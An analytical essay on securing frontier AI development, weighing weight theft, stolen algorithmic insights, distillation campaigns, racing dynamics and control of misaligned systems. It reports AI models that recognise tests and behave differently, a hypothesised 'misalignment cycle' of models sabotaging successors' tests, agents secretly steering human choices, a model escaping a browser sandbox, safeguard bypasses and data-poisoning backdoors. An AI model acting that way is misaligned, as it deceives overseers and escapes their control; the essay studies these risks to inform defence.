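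Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem, because they may behave differently in them. Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence of this, including an outside evaluation in Astra's own safety documentation. They also report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish normal models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as Anthropic's "Hacker-Opus". A good result from such tests is therefore only weak evidence of good aims. Astra's results still show that its conduct improved in situations where Sol's was often bad, which matters for anyone using the model now. They are much weaker evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because it could probably recognise tests more reliably and would have more to gain from passing them.

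OpenAI supplements training with other AI systems that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised. But it says these safeguards cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues).

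### Controlling a more capable system

Even a misaligned system might do little harm if people limited what it could do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that people can control a system without matching its intelligence. They care more about its power, meaning what it can change in the world, and people can decide how much power to give it. A company can grant a system only the permissions its task requires, install automatic cut-offs, and trust it with major tasks only after it has proved reliable on minor ones. For example, a bank can cap the sums a trading program moves even if no one at the bank understands how the program chooses its trades.

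Carlsmith stresses that seeking power is much easier than getting it. A system might need money, chips, factories or human helpers, and people with capable AI systems of their own would oppose it. Society would also have been strengthening its defences for years.

Many limits on AI systems are software, and software has flaws. OpenAI reports that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. In one expert-led test, it escaped a web browser's sandbox, which is meant to isolate a page from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. Limits that are good enough to stop present models may therefore not hold against a superintelligence, unless defenders use AI to find and repair the flaws first.

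Companies also have reasons to loosen the limits. A system that runs a research laboratory needs far more access than a trading program, and waiting for human approval slows it down. Human oversight is already limited. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Chan and colleagues write that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the expertise to notice problems and the opportunity to fix them.

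If AI systems did most of the research, they would do much of the work of aligning a superintelligence. Pistillo and colleagues describe a possible "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned system influences the training of its successor or sabotages its tests, and the more capable successor does the same to the next. Nobody has shown that a developer's models have gone through such a cycle. The same automation could also make systems safer. Chan and colleagues mention that AI systems working on their own have already found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did.

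Whether automated research makes a superintelligence safer depends partly on how well people can judge the work for themselves. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option. The people working with them chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some would probably have chosen it anyway, so the agents may have changed fewer decisions than that. But a superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive than these present-day agents.

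## From high stakes to the case for security

Faster research, explosive growth, military dominance and loss of control are all reasons to think that superintelligence would matter enormously. They are not yet reasons to guard a data centre. The argument for securing frontier training needs seven premises:

1. Superintelligence may come, and its consequences would be very large.
2. How it turns out depends on who holds the systems and how carefully developers build them.
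3. Theft or tampering would make bad outcomes likelier.
4. Capable adversaries will try.
5. Present defences would not stop them.
6. Better defences take years to build.
7. The benefit of better defences exceeds their cost.

If all seven are true, laboratories should start building much stronger defences now.

The first premise gets most of the attention, but it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own, because security must also change the outcome. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive and one laboratory protects its weights perfectly, but a competitor gives away an equally capable model four months later. Security has then delayed wider access by four months, which may or may not matter. If superintelligence would turn out well whoever built it, a theft would cost the victim money but do little other harm. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that any superintelligence built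 with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, it would hardly matter who had it, and security would help only by giving people more time to stop development.

Premises 4 and 5 are largely questions of fact. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports a poll at a November 2024 AI security workshop, where 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most people do. Thiergart estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs rather than determined states.

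### Who holds the systems, and how careful they are

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that how the transition to very powerful AI goes depends partly on where the most capable systems are first built. Like coup plotters, authoritarian governments could use AI to replace the people they now need for surveillance and repression. The essay also claims that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

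Anthropic competes with these companies, and refusing malicious requests is different from keeping a superintelligence under control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American laboratory. The figures are better evidence that developers differ in how careful they are than that one country can be trusted with superintelligence.

Whether a theft does harm also depends on who steals the model and from whom. If a would-be dictator had sole control of the best model, a theft that gave others a copy might make the world safer. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes two clearer cases. In one, a terrorist uses an unguarded model to make a biological weapon. In the other, a state or company steals a self-improving model, runs it without proper controls and loses control of the result. Both are dangerous regardless of which governments deserve trust.

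More time and effort spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts that risk at 7 per cent if strong international cooperation allows about ten years of extensive safety work, and at 75 per cent if there is almost no dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements, but even a gap a quarter as large would be a strong reason to care about how much time developers will have for safety work.

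### A lead as time for caution

The best-known case for security is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* from June 2024. He worries most that a rival will steal a model's weights, which RAND calls the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, just before an intelligence explosion. The model could do AI research by itself, so even a rival that was far behind could use it to automate its own research and erase the leader's advantage.

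Aschenbrenner also saw that advantage as time available for caution. A laboratory with a lead of one to two years could spend an extra six months on alignment in the middle of an intelligence explosion and still be ahead. If its lead were only one to two months, the same pause would put its rival in front, so both sides would feel pressure to skip precautions even if both preferred to go slowly.

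He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights would have mattered little. In his view, algorithmic insights needed protection much earlier than weights, because a technique stolen in 2024 could still be useful in every later training run. RAND adds that insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread so widely within a company.

Aschenbrenner's example of how one secret can matter comes from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. With no published figure to correct the error, the German project relied on heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive wrong turn. A modern AI company has a harder task than withholding a single measurement, because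 it has to keep thousands of employees from passing on what they know.

### How his predictions have held up

Several of Aschenbrenner's predictions have come true or are close to it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with foreseeing that electricity would limit the growth of data centres, and that models would soon master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The best model scored about 60 per cent when he wrote, and by May 2026 one had reached 94 per cent. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. In a comment on Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do?* (2026), the scorecard's author lists the three on track as AI's growing abilities, the pace of scaling and the level of investment. The two open predictions were AGI by 2027 and a government takeover of the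 leading projects.

In a March 2026 review, for which Claude did most of the analysis, Harris called Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of the review was $60 billion. That is a fairly small error for such a specific forecast, and AI companies' sales have grown quickly since.

The prediction that clearly failed matters more for the security argument. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall well behind as the leading companies stopped publishing their methods, but according to the scorecard, the best open models from DeepSeek and Qwen were three to six months behind the frontier. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open models.

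Aschenbrenner could reply that this is what happens when laboratories fail to protect their secrets. Anthropic, however, says that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but have kept up by smuggling American chips, renting them in other countries and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. None of these methods requires breaking into a laboratory, so if Anthropic is right, stopping every spy would preserve only part of the lead.

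Nobody can yet tell whether Aschenbrenner was right to predict that China would obtain the key breakthroughs by theft. One commenter on *How did Leo do?* said that China had not launched a state cyberattack to steal weights or algorithmic secrets, perhaps because distillation is cheaper. Another replied that evidence of espionage would not necessarily have appeared by now. That reply is reasonable, since the victims of successful espionage may never find out, but the lack of evidence can't count in Aschenbrenner's favour either.

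### Why a small lead makes the leader careless

A simple model explains why a leader would give up safety as its lead shrinks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

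Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can expect s − Δ from overtaking and s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader has lowered its own safety to

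s = Δ/e.

At e = 1, a lead of 0.5 therefore lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If a theft cut the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise to 90 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss theft, but their formula expresses Aschenbrenner's point that a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains s·e·ε/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

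Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

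The danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows that cutting corners could decide the race, whereas a team without that information has to allow for the possibility that it would have won anyway. More information generally makes the race more dangerous, but in the last row, where capability counts for little and enmity is low, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

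This gives laboratories another reason for secrecy. A spy who only reports how close the race is could make it more dangerous without stealing anything that helps build a model. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also hinder trust. In every case they study, lower enmity reduces the risk, so a laboratory that hid its progress but made its rivals more hostile could end up worse off.

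The model is much simpler than the real race. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, only the first AI matters, and everyone knows exactly how much each precaution slows a team down. The model supports the direction of premise 3, but it can't be used to estimate how much risk a real theft would add.

### A worked case: the theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a theft in detail. In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has built Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence uses an insider's administrator access to copy Agent-2's weights. The thieves take about 4 per cent of the file from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic, and finish in under two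 hours.

The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks OpenBrain to stop using the model until the team knows more. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

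The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the developers slow down. So even in this scenario, the theft makes caution harder but still possible.

The two-month figure may also exaggerate the pressure on OpenBrain. In August, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's only 10-fold, mainly because DeepCent has fewer chips. If DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months earlier, it would need more than two months at its current pace to catch up with a paused OpenBrain. OpenBrain could therefore pause for somewhat longer than its executives seem to think without losing its lead, provided DeepCent didn't speed up in the meantime.

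OpenBrain also has domestic competitors, which start the scenario three to nine months behind. The theft cuts China's delay by four months, but if the nearest domestic competitor were still three months behind, OpenBrain's lead over its closest rival would shrink by only one month, from three to two. A government could order all its own companies to slow down together, and then only the foreign rival's delay would matter. Without such an order, American companies could use up much of the time that security protects by competing with each other.

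The scenario is an informed story, not evidence that a theft will happen. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later work from the AI Futures Project, also has China steal Agent-2 while more than six months behind. Both come from the same group, so their agreement adds little support for expecting a theft.

### Defences with long lead times

Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that laboratories can't wait until a model is clearly dangerous before they start building strong defences, because secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI advances in months.

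Estimates of how long it would take to reach SL5, the highest level of protection, vary widely. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says SL5 could require five years of research and development. In the scenario behind Dean's forecast, a top-priority government effort gets from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, with AI systems that are already superhuman at cybersecurity. At the November 2024 workshop, 15 of 27 participants rejected the idea that SL5 would take less than six months if the government made AI security its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion, while six agreed with it.

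Part of the delay comes from hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists a tamper-resistant module for storing weights among the ten most important projects in the field, and engineers still have to design and build it. The paper also says that AI companies face threats from states that no company can meet alone, so some of the work depends on cooperation with governments. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, but the module has yet to be built whether or not they are right about what is most urgent.

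A laboratory has to start building its defences early enough to finish them by the time it needs them. If they take five years and AI can do nearly all AI research by 2032, as METR's simpler model predicted, work has to begin in 2027. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, even a one-year programme had to begin by the end of 2026. Under most of the forecasts, premise 6 therefore means that laboratories have to decide about security now.

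Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive very soon also weaken the case for the most ambitious security programmes. A five-year programme that begins in 2027 can't protect weights that someone steals the same year, so a laboratory that expects superintelligence so soon should prioritise measures it can finish in months. It should still begin the longer work in case the forecast is wrong.

### What the premises add up to

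An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence in the period that matters. If it comes, stronger security makes theft 30 percentage points less likely, and a theft would make a catastrophe 5 points likelier. Security then reduces the risk of catastrophe by

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. That is about one chance in 333. The next table varies the assumptions.

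| Chance of superintelligence | Reduction in the chance of theft | Added risk of catastrophe after theft | Catastrophic risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 points | 5 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 30 points | 5 points | 0.75 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 5 points | 0.1 points |
| 20% | 30 points | 1 point | 0.06 points |
| 20% | 30 points | 0 points | 0 |
| 50% | 60 points | 20 points | 6 points |
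| 5% | 10 points | 1 point | 0.005 points |

Because the three numbers are multiplied, halving any of them halves the benefit. The third is the hardest to estimate. Greenblatt's figures differ by 68 points between the most and least careful plans, so 5 points for losing much of a lead isn't unreasonably high. But his plans differ in political will and international cooperation as well as lead time, so we can't use them to estimate how much risk a theft alone would add. The third number could even be negative if a theft prevented someone from seizing power.

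Security may also create risks. It could slow a careful leader, give one group sole control of the best models or, as Katzke and Futerman fear, lead rivals to attack a project they can't spy on. In the first row of the table, security removes 1.5 points of risk (30 per cent of 5 points) in a world where superintelligence arrives. If it added 1.5 points in other ways, there would be no net benefit.

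Someone could object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an example in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely he is to keep his promise, he can always offer a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Similarly, if the loss from superintelligence is nearly unlimited, any security measure with any chance of helping might seem worthwhile.

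The example doesn't depend on extreme probabilities or extreme stakes. People insure their houses against fires that have less than a one in 333 chance of happening. If a catastrophe cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, reducing its probability by 0.3 percentage points would be worth $300 billion. With the lowest numbers in the table, the reduction would be worth $5 billion. Both amounts are finite, and a government could compare them with the cost of security.

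The objection is stronger near the bottom of the table. In the last row, security lowers the risk by one chance in 20,000, and that figure rests on three guesses that could each be far too high. Counting trillions of future lives to rescue the argument there would use the size of the stakes to make up for weak evidence. The same stakes would also magnify any harm from security itself, and would strengthen the case for alignment research or an agreement to slow down just as much. Strict security therefore has to do more good than those alternatives would with the same money and time.

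## What a thief would gain

The danger a theft adds depends on what the thief takes and can do with it. A rival can acquire a developer's abilities by copying its model's weights, by learning its algorithmic insights, or by distillation. Copying the weights usually requires a break-in or a disloyal insider, while distillation requires only customer accounts.

| Route | What the taker gets | What is still missing | Why the gain fades |
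|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | A finished model | Chips to run it, and the means to build the next one | Newer models overtake it |
| Learning insights | Better methods for every later model | Chips, data and skilled staff | Others find or publish the same methods |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | A capable model to train, and chips for further training | Each new model has to be distilled again |

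### Stolen weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, points out that a thief with a model's weights can run and adapt the model at once, without doing any research. The weights also reveal some of the techniques used to build the model. They don't include the training data, the training environments or the records of failed experiments, so the thief would struggle to build a successor.

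The stolen model would also become outdated quickly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. If both trends continued, a new frontier model a year after the theft would be trained with about fifteen times as much effective compute as the stolen one.

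A thief would need chips to run a stolen model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a single copy would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal gang might rent that many, but a country that wanted to compete with American AI companies would need far more. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. If China stole the best American model and both countries used the same share of their chips to run it, the United States could run about five copies for every Chinese one.

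The thief might also get less work out of each chip. Many of the techniques developers use to run a trained model faster are in the surrounding software rather than in the weights. If the thief's software were half as efficient, the American advantage would grow from fivefold to more than tenfold.

Because models are expensive to run, stolen weights are worth less to a thief who wants to sell AI services or automate research. Sometimes a free model would be a better value. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in June 2026 that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to run. For many commercial uses, a company would have had little reason to steal GPT-5.5.

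### What two years of insights are worth

A thief who steals algorithmic insights must still train a model, but can use them to improve every model it trains afterwards. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, compute needs halve three times in two years, so current methods need one-eighth as much compute as methods from two years ago. A laboratory with two-year-old methods that stole the current ones could spend $100 million to train a model that would otherwise have cost it $800 million.

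How long this advantage lasts depends on the thief's staff. If they could only copy the stolen methods without improving them, the advantage would fall to fourfold after eight months and twofold after sixteen, and after two years the laboratory would be no better off than if it had kept making its own discoveries at the usual rate. If they could improve the stolen methods as fast as they had improved their old ones, the laboratory would stay two years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

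Few serious rivals are likely to be two years behind. If a laboratory's methods were only four months out of date, stealing the current ones would make its computing power go about 1.4 times as far (2^(4/8)). That's still worth having, but it's much less than the eightfold gain for a laboratory two years behind.

Stealing insights also doesn't narrow a gap in chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips and two-year-old methods has an eightieth of the leader's effective compute. Stealing all of the leader's methods would raise this to a tenth. The developer would still need more chips, or better methods than the leader's, to close the rest of the gap.

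Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. People sometimes cite DeepSeek as proof that clever methods can replace chips, but analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run.

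Rivals can also learn a lot without spying. Ideas spread through gossip, job changes and published clues, according to Epoch AI. A small team of academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other laboratories built their own within months. Once rivals know that something works, they know where to put their effort. They still have to get it working and train a new model, which might take another three months. Epoch AI also doubts that copying innovations can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

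The most valuable secrets are therefore those that rivals would take a long time to discover themselves, and some of these are very easy to steal. A complete training system may contain tens of thousands of lines of code, but other insights fit into a few sentences that an employee can remember. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give the example of reinforcement learning from human ratings. Someone who learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a new model, but could have made every later language model more helpful.

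### How much does distillation give away?

Answers are most valuable for distillation when they include the reasoning behind them, because the reasoning shows the student (the model that trains on the answers) how to approach a problem. Companies now often hide this reasoning, so distillers try to trick their models into writing it out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around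 its access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Alibaba's operators allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to every request, then used the results to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

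Even if the figures are accurate, they are weak evidence of how much the Chinese models improved. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, discusses the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. His own team used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data for Olmo 3, so the two companies had enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training. He still doubts that the data was crucial.

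Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, disagree. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it helped them. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-5 several months after R1 came out.

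The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that distillation gives models a good start in reasoning but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress.

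Experiments with DeepSeek's own models give a better idea of what distillation can transfer. Epoch AI compares R1 with "student" models, which are smaller Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 97 per cent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 94 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84 per cent. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the scores were 72, 62 and 34 per cent. The smallest student came much closer to R1 in mathematics than in science. Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it considers weak, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

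Distillation also can't replace all later training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn largely from its own attempts, which requires chips and training environments. Lambert thinks distillation contributes less as this stage grows. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, losing access would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent labs that lack the data of the big technology companies.

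Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a natural test of these views. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the company's claim in October 2026 that they had cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese models kept improving as fast as before, distillation would look less important than the agencies think. However, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes unverified reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to distilling OpenAI's model. One company's safeguards may do little while its competitors' models remain easier to distil.

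### When a similar model will soon be free

If an open model will match the stolen one within a few months, the thief gains only those months. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis that puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Just Security gives an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. At today's pace, a lead this short is a weak reason to protect every frontier model against the most capable intelligence services.

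The lag is larger than average in some fields. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report the results in *Sovereign by necessity*. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Another test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

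| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws that let the model run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers had turned off the closed models' external safeguards, as a thief would. The comparison with Kimi K3 is therefore a fair guide to what a thief would gain, though it overstates the closed models' advantage for ordinary customers. In July, someone who wanted the best available hacking model would have gained a lot by stealing a closed model.

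The lag might also be short partly because security is weak. Better protection would lengthen the lag if Chinese laboratories keep up mainly through distillation and leaked insights, but would change little if they keep up mainly through their own research. How much they rely on distillation is still disputed.

The lag could grow for other reasons. Epoch AI says the huge data centres under construction in the United States could widen the gap in compute with China in the near term, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. It thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. American companies could also keep their best models to themselves, and developers of open models could stop publishing them. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, has already moved partly in that direction.

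The case for security is much stronger if AI research speeds itself up. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the leader's pace has risen tenfold after 17.5 months, and each of its chips supports 29 times as much research labour as a chip belonging to a rival four months behind. If the rival stole the leader's software at that point, it would have 29 times as much research labour as before without buying more chips. If it had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up immediately, and the leader would lose the time it might have spent on safety.

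A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would still advance at only a tenth of the leader's pace. The leader's software would double in efficiency about every twelve days at first and then faster, so the stolen copy would be badly out of date within weeks. An intelligence explosion therefore makes a theft more valuable at first but makes the gain fade sooner, so a rival short of chips would have to keep stealing.

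### Thieves who want to do harm

For a thief who wants to attack hospitals or power companies, a model older than OpenAI's latest is good enough if it can still break into their systems. The developer's safeguards may be the main obstacle to using it for this.

A stolen copy runs without the developer's filters, and the thief can train it further to try to remove its tendency to refuse. The developer also can't see what the copy is doing or switch it off, so the copy would keep running even if the developer disabled the model for its own users. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone.

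OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show what a stolen copy might be able to do. In September 2026, Astra became the first model the company placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

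Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 32 per cent for Kimi K3. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In a separate test led by experts, it combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

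These results come from a version with fewer restrictions than most customers get. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. That is good protection when the company can also detect and ban people who keep trying, but much weaker against a thief, who can make as many attempts as they like without anyone noticing.

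The cost of running a stolen model would also do little to stop thieves. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March 2026 that a full AI-run attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65, or £65,000 for a thousand attempts. No public model could complete that attack at the time, and a larger model would cost more to run, but these amounts are still tiny compared with the cost of running a commercial service or an automated laboratory.

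Attackers already do considerable damage with models they can rent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each used Claude against many victims. A year earlier, similar campaigns would have required many skilled people. One criminal operation used a single stolen login token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A group linked to Russian intelligence had AI agents rewrite its malicious software whenever security products detected it.

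All of these attackers used Anthropic's less capable models. The company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards, though it can only report the misuse it noticed. There is other evidence that the safeguards make a difference. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's hacking abilities and switched to other models when the safeguards made the results worse. Stealing the weights would have got around those safeguards.

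Open models may soon make such thefts less necessary. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, which an American government centre rated the most capable open model for hacking so far, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass. But even a few months' head start can matter a great deal to defenders. If a company lets them use a new model first, they can find and fix many flaws before attackers have anything comparable. A theft before release would remove that head start, so an unreleased model may be the most dangerous one to lose.

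Good basic security still helps. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and systems without the latest updates. Astra's results suggest that this may soon change.

The danger also depends on who steals the model. The states most able to steal a frontier model have good reasons to keep it to themselves, since terrorists and criminals could use it against them too. A theft by such a state would not immediately make the model available to everyone, but it would create a second copy, which the state might guard less carefully than the original owner did.

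Someone building a biological weapon could use a stolen model to explain a procedure or suggest why an experiment had failed, but they would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. The added danger therefore depends on how often would-be attackers fail because they lack knowledge rather than practical skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights could matter even without stolen weights, because inexpensive techniques applied after training might let small teams make freely available models more capable. Defenders would also need a longer head start than in cybersecurity, since a software company can often fix a flaw within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes at least months.

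## Tampering with training, and models that act outside their limits

Someone who secretly changes the training data, the code or the weights affects what the finished model does for its owner and every customer, whereas stealing a copy of the weights leaves the original unchanged. Keeping the weights secret isn't enough to prevent this tampering, because a laboratory could still train the model on text that a foreign spy wrote.

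### Data, code and hidden loyalties

Developers collect much of their training data from the internet, so an attacker may be able to poison it by publishing pages that teach a model some hidden behaviour, without breaking into any systems. Researchers call the behaviour a backdoor if it appears only after a particular signal, known as the trigger. A model with a backdoor might write sound code for most users but flawed code for those who mention a certain ministry.

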